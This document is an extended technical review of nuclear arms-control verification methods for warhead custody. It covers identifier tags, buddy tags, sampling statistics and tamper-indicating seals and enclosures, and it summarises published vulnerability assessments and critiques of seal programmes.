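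To check the device, a reader sends it a challenge that only a device with the right private key can answer correctly. Lifting or sliding the film changes its resistances, so the device derives a different key and gives the wrong response. Because the key depends on the film's bond to the container, the device protects against lifting, which an ordinary cryptographic tag can't do.

This response is either right or wrong, unlike the particle tag's score. The device still needs a threshold, though, because resistance varies with temperature and age, and any device of this kind has to tolerate small variations before it derives the key. If it tolerates too little, it will reject containers that nobody has tampered with, and if it tolerates too much, it may miss a careful attempt to lift the film. The article gives no error rates or results of independent tests. A Sandia manager made the claim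 that nobody can counterfeit the signature when the laboratory was looking for companies to license the device.

### One untagged item is enough

Tags can help inspectors verify a limit on weapons, as well as find the same container again. Fetter and Garwin started from the fact that a ban is easier to verify than a limit. One sighting of a banned weapon proves a violation, but if a treaty allows 100 missiles, seeing one doesn't show whether the limit has been exceeded.

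Counting missiles at one site after another doesn't give inspectors a reliable total. Suppose they find 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at a second in June and 50 at a third in December. They can't tell whether the country has 120 missiles, because some may have moved between visits. To get a total, they would have to inspect all the sites at the same time. This would take many inspectors and reveal where every missile was, which an enemy could exploit in a first strike.

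Suppose the treaty allows 100 missiles and the inspecting side issues exactly 100 tags, one for each. Any missile without a valid tag is then a violation, wherever it is found, and nobody has to know how many missiles are at any site. In Fetter and Garwin's words, tagging "transforms a numerical limit into a ban on untagged items". But if the host can copy a tag, or move one to whichever missile the inspectors are about to see, the ban no longer limits the total.

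The host could even attach the tags itself, provided the tags show if anyone removes them. It would gain little by keeping some back for emergencies, since each tag it held back would leave another missile untagged and open to discovery.

Tags prevent the host from mixing hidden weapons with permitted ones at inspected sites, so a hidden stockpile would need separate facilities, transport and staff. Tags don't reveal such a stockpile, however. Fetter and Garwin also doubted that inspectors would often find an untagged missile, because a host that had one on a site would probably delay or refuse the inspection. They worried that governments might come to accept only a missing tag as proof of cheating, when a refused inspection would be the more likely evidence.

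With warheads, inspectors also have to know which objects need a tag. A missile is easy to recognize, but a closed container without a tag may be empty or hold something the treaty doesn't cover. DeLand and colleagues would let inspectors look inside such a container or take a measurement to confirm that it holds no warhead. New START allowed a similar check that an object emitted no neutrons.

### A tag that stays beside the warhead

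A host may refuse to have anything attached to a warhead, for fear that it could affect the weapon or help an enemy target it. A permanent tag would also let inspectors recognise the same item at each visit, and so learn about its movements and repairs. In the early 1990s Sandia proposed a "buddy tag", which stays near the item without touching it. Jordan describes the original version for missiles in *Buddy Tag's Motion Sensing and Analysis Subsystem*, and DeLand and colleagues revived the idea for warheads.

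The host receives one buddy tag for each permitted warhead and can pair tags with warheads as it likes. When inspectors announce a visit to a site, all warheads and tags there have to stay where they are. The inspectors arrive a day or two later and count both. If a site has twelve warheads but only eleven tags, the host has one warhead too many. It can't bring a spare tag from another site after the announcement, because a motion sensor in each tag would record the journey.

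The sensor has to detect a stealthy move without reacting to passing traffic. Jordan tested a prototype by placing it 1.2 metres from a speed bump while a 27-tonne lorry drove over the bump, and 3.7 metres from a railway track while a locomotive passed at about 70 kilometres an hour. After processing, a signal equivalent to an acceleration of ten millionths of gravity stood out clearly from both sets of vibrations. Aircraft overhead and recordings of a magnitude 5 earthquake 140 kilometres away had little effect.

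Jordan argues that not even a state could move the tag smoothly enough to stay below that level, because real vehicles and roads are too rough. In principle, though, twelve hours of constant acceleration at ten millionths of gravity, followed by twelve more hours of equal deceleration, would carry the tag more than 180 kilometres.

DeLand and colleagues required the tag to signal any displacement of more than one metre and ignore any of less than 0.75 metres, figures they called arbitrary targets for development. Their prototype combined a small commercial computer with a motion sensor that cost several thousand dollars. Its batteries lasted for more than 24 hours, which may not cover the longest waiting period they considered, 48 hours. One reviewer warned that a cheat might nudge the tag, rotate it and nudge it again so that the recorded movements cancelled out, unless the software also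 tracked rotation. The team had not yet tested the prototype fully against its requirements, tried it in an exercise or had anyone attempt to defeat it. *Verifying Deep Reductions in the Nuclear Arsenals*, a later paper on the motion detector, reports extensive indoor and outdoor measurements, but these too tested the sensor, not the whole inspection.

The buddy tag depends on someone watching the site after the announcement so that the host can't drive surplus warheads away, and warheads are much easier to hide in traffic than missiles. Critics also pointed out that the host could leave a mock-up beside the tag and take the real warhead elsewhere. DeLand and colleagues suggested seals or occasional measurements to address this, though either would remove some of the simplicity that made the idea attractive.

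A buddy tag helps show that a country has no more warheads than it is allowed. The more basic problem for dismantlement is that the tag can't show that the warhead at the cell door is the one inspectors confirmed earlier. A chain of custody needs that link, so it still requires an attached tag or a feature of the container itself.

### How many containers to check

Inspectors rarely have time to read every tag. Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers and 10 of them are false, meaning that a proper check would expose a missing or counterfeit tag. The inspectors choose 100 at random. They miss all the false ones only if all 10 are among the 900 containers they leave alone. The first false container is among those 900 with a probability of 900/1,000, the second with 899/999, and so on:

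*chance of missing all ten = 900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991 ≈ 0.35*

The inspectors therefore have a chance of about 65 per cent of finding at least one. To reach 95 per cent they need about 260 checks. The number depends strongly on how many false containers there are:

| False containers among 1,000 | Chance that 100 random checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
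| 1 | 10 per cent | 950 |
| 10 | 65 per cent | About 260 |
| 50 | More than 99 per cent | About 60 |

Sampling is good at detecting large-scale cheating but poor at detecting the diversion of a single warhead. If one missing warhead would matter, inspectors have to check nearly every item.

The arithmetic also assumes that a check never misses a false container. If checking a false container exposes it only 80 per cent of the time, the chance of finding at least one with 100 checks drops from 65 to about 57 per cent.

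The selection has to be random, and the host must not learn it in time to rearrange the store. Fetter and Garwin imagined 100 untagged missiles in a deployment area, with each inspection covering 1 per cent of the area and having a 20 per cent chance of finding any given missile there. With four inspections a year, they calculated an 80 per cent chance of discovering the violation within two years. That is correct if the missiles are scattered independently. If the host kept all 100 together, an inspection would find them only if it covered that spot, and the chance of discovery over the same eight inspections would fall to about 8 per cent. Inspectors in a warhead store can avoid this problem by drawing individual container numbers at random from the whole store. If they instead choose a room and check everything in it, the host can put all the false containers in one room and hope they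 choose another.

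## Showing that a container has not been opened: seals and enclosures

An inspector who finds the right tag on a container still has to confirm that nobody has opened it since her last visit. Much of the practical experience with seals comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals on nuclear material, plant equipment and its own instruments. Its inspectors face the same sort of adversary as a warhead inspector would, but their containers hold no high explosive, so a seal that suits the IAEA may be unacceptable to the owner of a warhead.

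### Seals that close a loop

To fit a loop seal, an inspector threads a wire or optical fibre through the container's closure and fixes both ends inside a small body. Someone who wants to lift the lid has to cut the loop, pull an end out of the body, open the body and free the ends, or destroy the whole seal and fit a counterfeit.

The IAEA has used the metal cup seal since the 1960s. It is about the size of a coin and has a base and cap made of copper and brass. Before the seal leaves headquarters in Vienna, staff put solder inside it, scratch the surface and photograph the pattern. An inspector then runs a wire around the item, brings the ends together between the base and cap, and snaps the cap on. To check the seal months or years later, the inspector examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire and, according to the IAEA, takes all the parts back to Vienna. Staff there open the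 seal, compare the pattern with the photograph and look for signs of tampering.

The pattern is inside the seal, so a forger can't see what to copy until he has opened it. But checking the pattern uses up the seal and takes time. If inspectors cut a metal seal at the door of the dismantlement cell and sent it to a laboratory, technicians might take the warhead apart before the result came back.

The checks are also expensive. Heidi Smartt of Sandia told the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that the metal costs perhaps a dollar, but that examining the returned seals takes about two staff members, who judge the seals partly by touch. She called the process relatively subjective. In 2021 the IAEA verified 27,900 seals, of which more than 17,000 were passive seals, which need no power.

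The agency is now replacing the metal seal with the field-verifiable passive seal, which inspectors can check on the spot. Like the metal seal, it needs no tools or battery, but its body is aluminium and polycarbonate, with a unique pattern etched on the surface. When the inspector fits the seal, she takes three reference photographs using a special lens and light. On a later visit she takes new ones, and software helps her compare the two sets. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), which covers the year to June 2025, the replacement is still gradual.

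Unlike the old seal, the new one has its pattern on the outside, where the host can photograph it as easily as the inspector can. The security of the identifier therefore depends on how hard the etching is to reproduce.

### Loops that carry light

The reader device for a wire seal checks only the seal's body, so the inspector has to check the wire separately. If the loop is an optical fibre, she can test its whole length by shining light through it.

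The best-known passive version is the Cobra seal, whose loop is a bundle of fine plastic fibres. When the inspector closes the seal, a blade inside the body cuts some of the fibres at random. Light sent into the loop comes out only through the intact ones. She photographs the pattern of bright and dark points, then photographs it again on site at the next visit. Someone who cut the loop and spliced it would have to line up the fibres well enough to restore the pattern. Smartt and Gastelum note that one version, the Cobra 5, also has hematite flakes in its body, so a hole disturbs a second random pattern. A Cobra seal costs about 100 dollars.

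An electronic fibre seal runs on a battery and monitors the light in its fibre loop. If the light stops, the seal records the interruption and the time. This record makes the seal reusable, because the host can open the container for a declared reason while the inspectors are away, close it again, and let them compare the dated entry with the declaration later. A passive seal would only show that somebody had opened the container since the last visit. Electronic seals can cost a few thousand dollars each. Inspectors also have to be sure that the entries are genuine, because an intruder who could edit the memory could remove the record of an opening.

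The IAEA has begun to replace its standard electronic seal, the Electronic Optical Sealing System, with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal. By mid-2025 it had installed the new seal at eight facilities in four states, and it finished designing a wireless version in 2024. It reports availability above 99.9 per cent for its electronic seals, cameras and unattended instruments. This figure is based on system failures divided by system uses, so a seal that someone had opened undetected would still count as working.

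Some stores hold too many containers to seal each one conveniently. Laser curtains, which detect anyone entering an area, can replace the seals on individual casks. By the end of 2024 the IAEA had them at five facilities in four states.

### Brittle labels and a brittle body

An adhesive seal is a label that the inspector sticks across the join between lid and container. The label is made of frangible material, which breaks instead of stretching, so peeling it off or lifting the lid should destroy it. The inspector looks for cracks and checks the seal's number on the spot. Stores often use adhesive or cable seals on metal containers of nuclear material, according to *Development of tamper-indicating devices to support the modernization of nuclear inventory management* (2025). The paper describes a project to replace visual checks with radio-readable seals, partly to reduce the time workers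 spend near radioactive material. An adhesive seal's reliability also depends on the glue and the surface underneath. A label on dusty or flaking paint may come loose even if no one has tampered with it.

Savannah River National Laboratory and Sandia applied the idea of frangibility to a loop seal. They designed their ceramic seal to replace the IAEA's metal one while letting inspectors check it on site. Smartt, Krementz and Kuhn (2014), in *Current Research on Containment Technologies for Verification Activities*, describe the seal as a cylinder 25 millimetres high and 24 millimetres across. The inspector presses the wire into winding grooves in the base, which grip it, then inserts a battery and snaps on the cap to close the seal, which turns on the electronics. She then connects a reader and loads the secret cryptographic keys. The seal accepts keys only once, so an intruder can't load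 new ones later.

The seal's body is alumina, a ceramic strong enough for ordinary handling but likely to shatter under attack into fragments that are hard to reassemble. A transparent coating glows under ultraviolet light, and a cut or drill hole should interrupt the glow. The electronics inside monitor thin conducting layers and the connection between cap and base, and record a tamper event if either breaks. Each message in the seal's memory carries a code calculated from the secret key, the seal's number, a message counter and the clock. A reader that holds the same key can therefore detect a forged or repeated message. The designers expected the seal to last 12 years even under demanding conditions.

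The prototype's electronics did not monitor the wire, so a person could cut and repair it outside the body without leaving a record in the memory. The inspector would have to find the repair by eye or with a separate instrument.

The Savannah River team often had to choose between a seal's sensitivity and its tolerance of ordinary wear. In *Development of a Ceramic Tamper Indicating Seal*, Krementz, Brinkman and colleagues first considered both electrically conducting and fluorescent coatings. A scratch changed the resistance of indium tin oxide more than that of the other coatings they tried, which made it promising for detecting tampering. But the same sensitivity meant that an accidental knock in a busy plant could look like tampering, and the team stopped work on conducting coatings after a year.

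The team also wanted to identify each body by scanning its surface with a laser. The scanner turns the reflections into a string of bits and counts how many match those from an earlier scan. Two unrelated strings agree in about half of their places by chance, so scans of different surfaces score 50 to 55 per cent. A score above 65 per cent should indicate the same surface, but the team wanted more than 80 per cent. In the first trials the scanner could not consistently recognise the alumina bodies. Results depended on the surface's roughness and the manufacturer's finish, and the operator had to place the seal within 1 millimetre and half a degree of its earlier position. Scans of samples taken before and after coating matched by less than 60 per cent, so inspectors would have to take the reference scan after coating.

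Radiation might also damage the electronics. In simulations, the seal gave little protection against high-energy gamma rays and fast neutrons. The team had not yet exposed finished seals to radiation to find how much they could withstand. Such a test for a warhead container seal should reproduce the radiation it would receive from the warhead over the full storage period.

Smartt, Krementz and Kuhn planned field trials for 2015 and 2016. The IAEA eventually chose its simpler seal without electronics.

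| Seal | Evidence of opening | How the inspector reads it | Where | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cup | Cut wire, damaged body or wrong pattern inside | Opens it and compares photographs | Laboratory | No |
| Field-verifiable passive | Cut wire, damaged body or wrong surface pattern | Compares photographs | On site | No |
| Passive fibre loop | Changed pattern of light | Lamp and camera | On site | No |
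| Electronic fibre loop | Dated entry in memory | Electronic reader | On site, or remotely with a data link | Yes |
| Adhesive label | Torn or broken label | Eye | On site | No |
| Ceramic (prototype) | Broken body, gap in coating or entry in memory | Ultraviolet lamp and electronic reader | On site, with laser scans of a sample in a laboratory | Yes |

### The walls around the seal

None of these seals records a hole in the container's wall, and an intruder could close the hole and repaint it.

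How small an opening inspectors must be able to detect depends on what they want to prevent. To swap a whole warhead, the host has to cut out a large panel and weld it back, which leaves a long seam. To interfere with the electronics of a camera or a seal, the host may need only a hole for a thin tool, which is very hard to find by eye. A drum 60 centimetres wide and 90 centimetres tall has a surface area of about 2.3 square metres, and a hole 2 millimetres across occupies roughly one part in 700,000 of it.

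One remedy is to give the container a surface that is hard to repair. A cut through anodised aluminium exposes metal with a different texture from the oxide layer above it. The IAEA powder-coats its equipment cabinets because this makes patches easier to notice. Inspectors can also wrap the item in several layers of film printed with different ink patterns, shrink the film with heat and photograph the result, or apply compounds that give a characteristic signal under X-rays.

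These surfaces need no power, but somebody has to inspect all of them, including the back and the underside. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures with Visually Obvious Tamper Response* (Smartt, Benin and colleagues, 2019) describes how inspectors check the anodised casing of one IAEA camera system by looking at and feeling both the outer and inner faces. That is practical for a camera but laborious for a store full of drums, and on a warhead container inspectors would never see the inner face. Random patterns of hematite flakes don't solve the problem either. Smartt and Gastelum considered it unfeasible to compare them over an entire wall or even a large cabinet panel.

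### Fibres, currents and conducting cloth

Optical fibres embedded in a container's walls protect it in the same way as a fibre loop, because a drill or saw that cuts one stops the light. Britain's AWE and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed this idea for warhead dismantlement. *Passive Tamper Indicating Enclosures Incorporating Embedded Optical Fibre* (Wynn, White and colleagues, 2011) presented a version that needs no power while it protects the item. *A Passive Tamper Indicating Enclosure For Use Within A Nuclear Weapons Monitoring* (White, Tanner and colleagues, 2012) added a second passive design, made of acrylic. Both papers also considered how the enclosure could carry its own unique identifier, which would make it harder to replace the whole box.

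The spacing of the fibres limits how small a hole such a wall can detect. If the gaps between them are 5 millimetres wide, a 2-millimetre drill can pass through without touching any. Closer spacing allows the wall to detect smaller holes, but the manufacturer then has more fibre to lay and the inspector has more to test.

A host that insists on its own container may not allow any of this. Inspectors can then use eddy-current scans to examine the wall as it is. Comparing a later scan with one made at the start should reveal drilling, plugging or rewelding, even under fresh paint. Smartt, Benin and colleagues illustrate the method with a scan of metal containing plugged holes 1 and 2 millimetres across. The example shows that the instrument can detect small repairs, but not how often it would miss holes or give false alarms on real containers. The method works only on conducting materials,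 and interpreting the scan requires a skilled inspector or software.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Whole Container Seal wraps the container in conducting fabric with small measuring circuits attached at intervals. The circuits measure the resistance between pairs of points, and software turns the readings into a map of the fabric. Damage should appear as a change on the map.

Smartt, Krementz and Kuhn report a test in which the team put a circuit on either side of a sheet 30 centimetres square and cut the sheet down the middle, between the circuits. The cut took 14 seconds. One second before it was complete, the resistance had risen by about 2.5 per cent, from 5.29 to 5.42 ohms. The reading jumped to the top of its range only when the sheet came apart.

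A long cut produced a small signal, so a drill hole would presumably produce a much smaller one, which the system would have to distinguish from changes due to temperature and humidity. The team corrected for temperature with a precision resistor on each circuit and was still testing how closely to space the circuits. A tighter grid would help detect small holes but would put more electronics close to the warhead.

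### Materials that change colour

Smartt and Gastelum concluded in 2015 that the choice of enclosures seemed limited and that inspectors needed materials with an obvious visual response. Sandia then tried to make a material that would permanently change colour wherever somebody damaged it.

The team's first idea was to fill a plastic with microscopic glass-like spheres containing a metal solution. Damage would burst the spheres, and the metal would react with the surrounding plastic. By March 2019 the chemists had a strong colour change, but the spheres did not break when ground between glass slides, and their shells were porous enough for the contents to leak out.

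The team later developed a version that reacts to air, so nothing has to burst. It soaked ordinary water beads in L-DOPA, a chemical that reacts with oxygen to form melanin, the brown pigment in skin and hair. The beads sit in an airtight body. If someone makes a hole in it, oxygen enters and the beads turn dark brown or black, starting near the damage, so an early inspection of an enclosure may show where the attack took place. Beads of several colours form a random swirl that also serves as an identifier. Sandia has made both loop seals and enclosures this way, using acrylic tubes of different diameters for the enclosures.

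In *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, White (2024) reports that the team drilled a sample with a bit about 1.6 millimetres wide and photographed the dark area as it spread, at 1.5 hours, 20 hours and 2 days. This spread is slow for an alarm but fast enough for an inspector who returns in six months.

An undamaged seal must also stay bright for those six months, which is harder to achieve. The loop seal needs plugs that let the wire through but keep air out. White's group made five seals of each of 14 versions, 70 in all, and left them undisturbed. After 3 days, 5 had given a false alarm. After 128 days, about 20 had, or nearly 30 per cent. Other seals had darkened without turning black, which would leave an inspector unsure whether they indicated tampering.

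The 70 seals included deliberate variations, so the 30 per cent figure does not predict how a finished product would perform. Some seals looked almost unchanged after 128 days, but that is less than a fifth of two years. White attributes the ageing mainly to changes in the plug material and proposes using commercial rubber instead. An enclosure avoids the plug problem because it doesn't need a wire through its wall, but it still has to keep out air for the whole storage period.

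### What decides the choice

The biggest choice is between passive and active equipment. An active seal can record when someone opened the container and, with a data link, alert inspectors before their next visit. But it needs a power source, a clock and a protected memory, and the host has to certify its electronics and software while the inspector has to authenticate them. A passive seal gives both sides less to check. It also keeps working if an inspection is delayed, whereas an active seal may run out of power.

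Explosive safety is a reason to prefer passive equipment on a warhead container. Electrical energy sets off a warhead's detonators, so safety reviewers have to consider stray current from a battery or circuit and any current a radio transmitter might induce in the wiring. A low-power seal outside a closed metal container may well be harmless, but somebody has to show this for the particular warhead and container. The same applies to some inspection methods, since an eddy-current scanner induces currents in the container wall and shrink film requires heat. Smartt and Gastelum warn that a host may forbid such active examination altogether.

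Seals that report their condition by radio add a secrecy problem, because the transmitter could also reveal the container's location or carry other information out of the bunker. A reader that plugs into or touches the seal avoids radio transmission, but an inspector has to be there to use it.

How the container's walls can be protected depends largely on who owns it. An inspector-owned container can be built with fibres or a special surface, but the host will have to check it before putting a warhead inside. If the host owns the container, inspectors may have to rely on scanning the existing metal. They could also place the host's container inside a larger enclosure of their own, if the building and handling equipment have room for it.

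Visual checks are cheap and easy for the host to understand, but they depend on the inspector's patience and judgment. Instruments produce a record that both sides can examine later, but they add equipment that must be approved. A camera with comparison software is a reasonable compromise for small seals. Visual inspection alone is an unreliable way to detect a careful repair to a large metal wall.

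### One warhead container, two years in storage

In this invented example, a host keeps one warhead in its own steel container for two years before dismantlement. Inspectors confirm the warhead on the first day and return after 6, 12, 18 and 24 months. The host forbids paint, glue, batteries and transmitters on the container, but allows a loop through the lid fastening and approved handheld instruments during visits. A host with different rules would need a different arrangement.

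The ban on batteries rules out electronic and ceramic seals, and the ban on glue rules out adhesive labels. The inspectors therefore cannot tell exactly when a container was opened, but their visits narrow the time to a six-month period. The colour-changing loop seal needs no power, but its prototypes have produced too many false alarms in much less than two years. A metal cup seal would last, but it would not give the inspectors an answer before the warhead enters the cell, which is when they need one.

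The remaining options are the passive fibre loop and the field-verifiable wire seal, and the inspectors use both on the same lid. The fibre lets them test the whole loop, and the wire seal has a different body and identifier, so an intruder must defeat two different seals. Using both also produces more false rejects. If each reading has a 1 per cent chance of a false reject, four readings of one seal over the two years give about a 4 per cent chance of at least one, and two seals give about 8 per cent. This is tolerable for a single warhead, because inspectors can compare a reject on one seal with the reading of the other.

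The inspectors choose an eddy-current scan for the walls because the container is steel and they are not allowed to coat it. They make the reference scan on the same day as warhead confirmation. If they waited, the host could cut and repair the wall first, and the reference would record the repair as normal. The host raises the container on a stand so that the inspectors can reach the underside. They scan it again on the last day, and at any visit where a seal or the paint looks wrong. Scanning at every visit would take longer and add little, because a repaired cut should still be there on the last day.

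If the safety reviewers rejected the scanner, the inspectors would need an outer enclosure with passive fibres in its walls. They would put the two seals on its lid instead and test the walls with light at each visit. The host would have to accept a bulkier load and certify the enclosure before the warhead arrived.

At 18 months the inspectors replace the wire seal and take the old one to a laboratory, where it can be examined more closely than in the bunker. The fibre loop stays on during the exchange. The laboratory has six months to report on the old seal before the container goes to the cell.

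## How seals have been defeated in tests, and what counters it

A host that stores a warhead for two years has plenty of time to practise defeating copies of its seals. Most of the published evidence on how well seals resist tampering comes from the Vulnerability Assessment Team, which Roger Johnston began leading at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1992 and which later worked at Argonne National Laboratory. The team reports defeating every design it has studied.

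### From 79 designs to 244

*Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* (Johnston, Garcia and Grace, 1995) covered 79 unpowered seal designs, some of them in use or under consideration for nuclear security and weapons control. By 1997 the team had extended the work to 94 designs, three of them electronic. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) describes 132 successful attacks on these designs, between one and three for each seal. Four researchers carried out all the attacks, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory press release.

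The attackers used tools and supplies that anyone can buy, and in some cases an ordinary machine shop. Some attacks took a lot of practice or the manual skill of an average artist, but many needed neither. One person could always carry the equipment, sometimes in a trouser pocket.

Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) reported 289 attacks on 198 seal designs in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*. In Johnston (2006), *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, the totals had risen to 393 attacks on 244 designs. Half of the 244 had critical, high-security uses, and 46 were in use for nuclear safeguards somewhere in the world.

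| | 94 designs (1997) | 244 designs (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 132 | 393 |
| Time to carry out | 4.3 minutes on average over all attacks (range 3 seconds to 125 minutes) | 1.4 minutes on average for each seal (median 43 seconds) |
| Cost of a first attack | $56 on average | $78 on average (median $5) |
| Cost of repeating it | Substantially less | 62 cents on average (median 5 cents) |
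| Extra attack time for each extra dollar spent on a seal | About 1 second | 0.3 seconds |

The earlier average of 4.3 minutes includes slow attacks on seals that also had a quick one, while the later average of 1.4 minutes counts only the fastest attack on each seal, so the drop does not mean that seals got worse. In both studies, price was a poor guide to security. The team's seals differed in price by a factor of 10,000, and the expensive electronic ones did not do substantially better than cheap mechanical ones. Electronic seals have more parts to attack, and inspectors tend to believe the electronic reader even when the seal has obvious damage.

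Whether an attack takes 43 seconds or two hours matters to a thief at a lorry stop, but it matters little to a host working on a container in its own bunker, unless a camera or an inspector is watching. The time the team needed to devise a successful attack is more worrying for warhead custody. It averaged 2.3 hours, with a median of 12 minutes. Becoming good at the attack often took much longer, but a host has that time. These were also low-tech attacks by a small group. The team had access to advanced equipment at Los Alamos but never found a seal that required it, so the tests reveal little about how much more a state's weapons laboratory could do.

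### How closely the inspector has to look

An attack that fools a hurried inspector may be obvious under a microscope. The team therefore sorts its defeats into four types, according to how thorough an inspection each would survive. Johnston and Garcia, in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, define them as follows:

| Type of defeat | Inspection that it survives |
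|---|---|
| 1 | The usual or recommended procedure |
| 2 | An unusually careful look at the outside of the seal |
| 3 | Opening the seal and looking carefully at the inside and outside |
| 4 | Examination with the best available forensic techniques |

The team rated about 15 per cent of its 289 defeats, or roughly 43, as type 4, meaning that it couldn't think of any method that would detect the attack. The rating is a judgement, because nobody can prove that no technology would detect an attack.

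The 15 per cent is also a share of attacks, not of seals. Even if each of the 43 attacks beat a different design, they would cover only 22 per cent of the 198 designs. For the other designs, the team had found attacks that some form of closer inspection should expose, which is a good reason to take used seals to a laboratory. But inspectors at the cell door depend on what they can see or photograph there, so a type 2 defeat may get past them.

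### Where an attack can start

Johnston counts at least 105 general ways to defeat a seal. Grouping them by what the host must access is useful for warhead custody.

To reopen a seal, an attacker needs only the one on the container. The attacker either opens it without damage or repairs and hides the damage afterwards. Closely examining that original seal is the best chance of finding any evidence that remains, because the evidence is on the seal itself.

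An attacker who counterfeits a seal can destroy the original because a copy will replace it. The copy may be a crude imitation or an exact duplicate made by staff at the factory. A random pattern protects against both better than a serial number does.

In a 2005 paper, Johnston and colleagues at Los Alamos reported that radio tags and contact memory buttons, small memory devices that an electronic reader has to touch, were easy to lift. They could also deceive the readers without copying the tags.

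A seal can be compromised long before it reaches the container. Someone may introduce a weakness during design, manufacture, shipping or storage. When the seal is fitted, an insider may apply the wrong one or leave the door slightly open behind it. Later, someone may change the list of serial numbers, the reader's software or the inspection report. A warhead host has unusually good opportunities to interfere, since its own staff may fit and remove the seals.

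The remaining attacks exploit inspectors' habits. Johnston and Garcia give the example of burglars who shake a bank's windows every night until the police stop hurrying to the alarm. A host could present a series of innocently damaged seals until inspectors treated a broken one as routine. It could also wait for someone to make a mistake. Defeating a seal, unlike a lock, requires fooling the person who inspects it, which is much harder to model in a laboratory than an attack on hardware.

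### How much weight the results can bear

The same difficulty limits what the tests prove. Johnston and Garcia say that sponsors were rarely willing to pay for blind tests, in which working inspectors receive a mixture of attacked and untouched seals without knowing which are which. Most sponsors were content to hear a description of an attack, watch a demonstration or look at an attacked seal. So "all seals defeated" mostly means that a skilled team found a way in and convinced itself and its sponsors that the usual inspection would miss it, not that inspectors missed it every time. Johnston and Garcia stress that inspectors sometimes miss crude attacks and sometimes notice subtle ones.

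Tests with real inspectors have the opposite bias. Security managers tend to send their best people, who expect trickery and look harder than they normally would.

Two small trials give some idea of how well people detect tampering and forgery. At a symposium on seals in Santa Barbara, 72 tamper-detection experts tried to pick out food and drug packages that an undergraduate had quickly opened and reclosed, and did no better than chance. However, that trial used shop packaging, not safeguards seals with reference photographs. In the other trial, researchers forged clay seal impressions with materials available thousands of years ago. Volunteers misjudged nearly a third of the impressions and flagged far too many as forged, although they knew that most were genuine. The forgeries were on average 7.5 or 9.5 per cent smaller than the originals, depending on the mould material, and a side-by-side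 comparison would have shown this.

The results also depend on which seals were tested. Of the 94 designs in the 1997 study, 28 were adhesive tapes and only two were passive fibre loops, which would be among the better candidates for a warhead container. The later study included more nuclear seals, but the published averages cover all 244 designs together. The team also had its own designs to promote. These studies are some twenty years old, so they don't cover the seals that the IAEA is now bringing into use.

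Other limitations mean that the tests may understate how easily a host could defeat a seal. The team often had few samples, and sometimes received only one seal, which it had to return undamaged, whereas a host could practise on hundreds. Such a test also has no natural end, so no one knows when the best attack has been found. A prospective host would almost certainly know about the subject too, since Johnston (2006), in *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, addressed a joint US-Russian working group on tamper-indicating devices in Moscow.

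Seal developers have responded at least partly by acknowledging the problem. An article on Sandia's colour-changing prototype, carried by the US defence information service DSIAC, describes the IAEA's concern about seals being bypassed, repaired and counterfeited, and presents the prototype as a possible solution. Nuclear Engineering International wrote that this area of security had advanced little over many decades. *Challenges in national nuclear security need specific viable solutions*, a letter in Physics Today, goes further and calls tamper detection and counterfeiting largely unsolved problems. But it also repeats the Los Alamos team's complaint about background checks at the IAEA, so it may not be independent support.

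A planner would need newer devices to be tested with the same kind of attack. Sandia's trials of its reflective particle tag and colour-changing loop seal did not include one.

The old results are strong evidence that being expensive, electronic or already in nuclear use is not a good reason to trust a seal. They don't show how likely a particular seal on a warhead container is to fail, which depends on the seal, the inspection and the host. Only a blind test of the whole arrangement could estimate that probability.

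### The charge of "security theater"

*Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, by Johnston and Warner, extends the criticism from individual seals to whole treaties. Security theater, a term from the security writer Bruce Schneier, means measures that look protective but do little to stop an adversary. Johnston and Warner think many seal programmes, including nuclear ones, are largely security theater because the seals are easy to defeat, the procedures are inadequate and the inspectors lack practice.

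They offer a checklist of 25 warning signs. Some concern the device, such as vague procedures for its use or the absence of a well-defined adversary. Others concern the people behind it, such as great pride in the technology, a conflict of interest or hostility to anyone who questions it. By their estimate, a typical nuclear seal programme shows 16 of the 25 signs, information barriers for warhead measurements show 17, and the rule that at least two people must be present near nuclear material shows 6.

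The percentages look more scientific than they are. Johnston and Warner chose the signs and did the scoring, and they concede that the scoring is debatable and that effective measures may show some of the signs. They also describe the two-person rule as largely unstudied, so its low score can't confirm that the checklist separates good measures from bad ones. The list is more useful as a set of awkward questions for a treaty's designers, such as whether anyone hostile to a seal has examined it, and whether they did so before the design was final.

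They accept some security theatre. An agreement may need a visible first step that is easy to negotiate, and reading a seal gives inspectors a reason to be inside the plant, where they can look around and talk to the staff. This access is useful, but it doesn't show whether the warhead at the cell door is the one the inspectors measured. The danger is that governments will come to rely on the seal to confirm that too.

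### Cheap fixes that few users adopt

Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006), in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, judged that 60 per cent of their attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures and another 27 per cent had feasible ones that were harder or more expensive. That leaves about 13 per cent with no practical countermeasure. Most of the countermeasures change how people fit and inspect the seal, and a few change the seal itself.

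These changes belong to the use protocol, the rules for buying, storing, fitting, inspecting, removing and disposing of a seal, for any laboratory examination of it, and for training the people involved. Johnston and Garcia consider a seal no better than its use protocol, and they often found that users had never properly defined a protocol.

Some of the remedies are simple. Most inspectors don't have a genuine seal to compare against, though the clay trial suggests that having one could help a lot. Many companies are careless with used seals, which a forger can use for parts. Inspectors should also know the most likely attacks on the seal they are using and practise examining seals that have been tampered with. A warhead inspectorate could do all of this before the first visit if it had many spare seals, a team to attack them and time for the inspectors to study the results.

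Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco found that users almost never made even the simple changes. One reason is that a manager who adopts a fix may seem to be admitting past negligence. Johnston and Garcia describe managers who were alarmed by an attack and relieved to hear of a simple remedy, but then didn't use it. Manufacturers have little reason to advertise countermeasures, because doing so draws attention to the weakness. A treaty could make good practice mandatory, but staff may then concentrate on satisfying the written rules and stop looking for cheating. A remedy can also open a new weakness, so the team recommends another round of attacks after every change, though users rarely arrange one.

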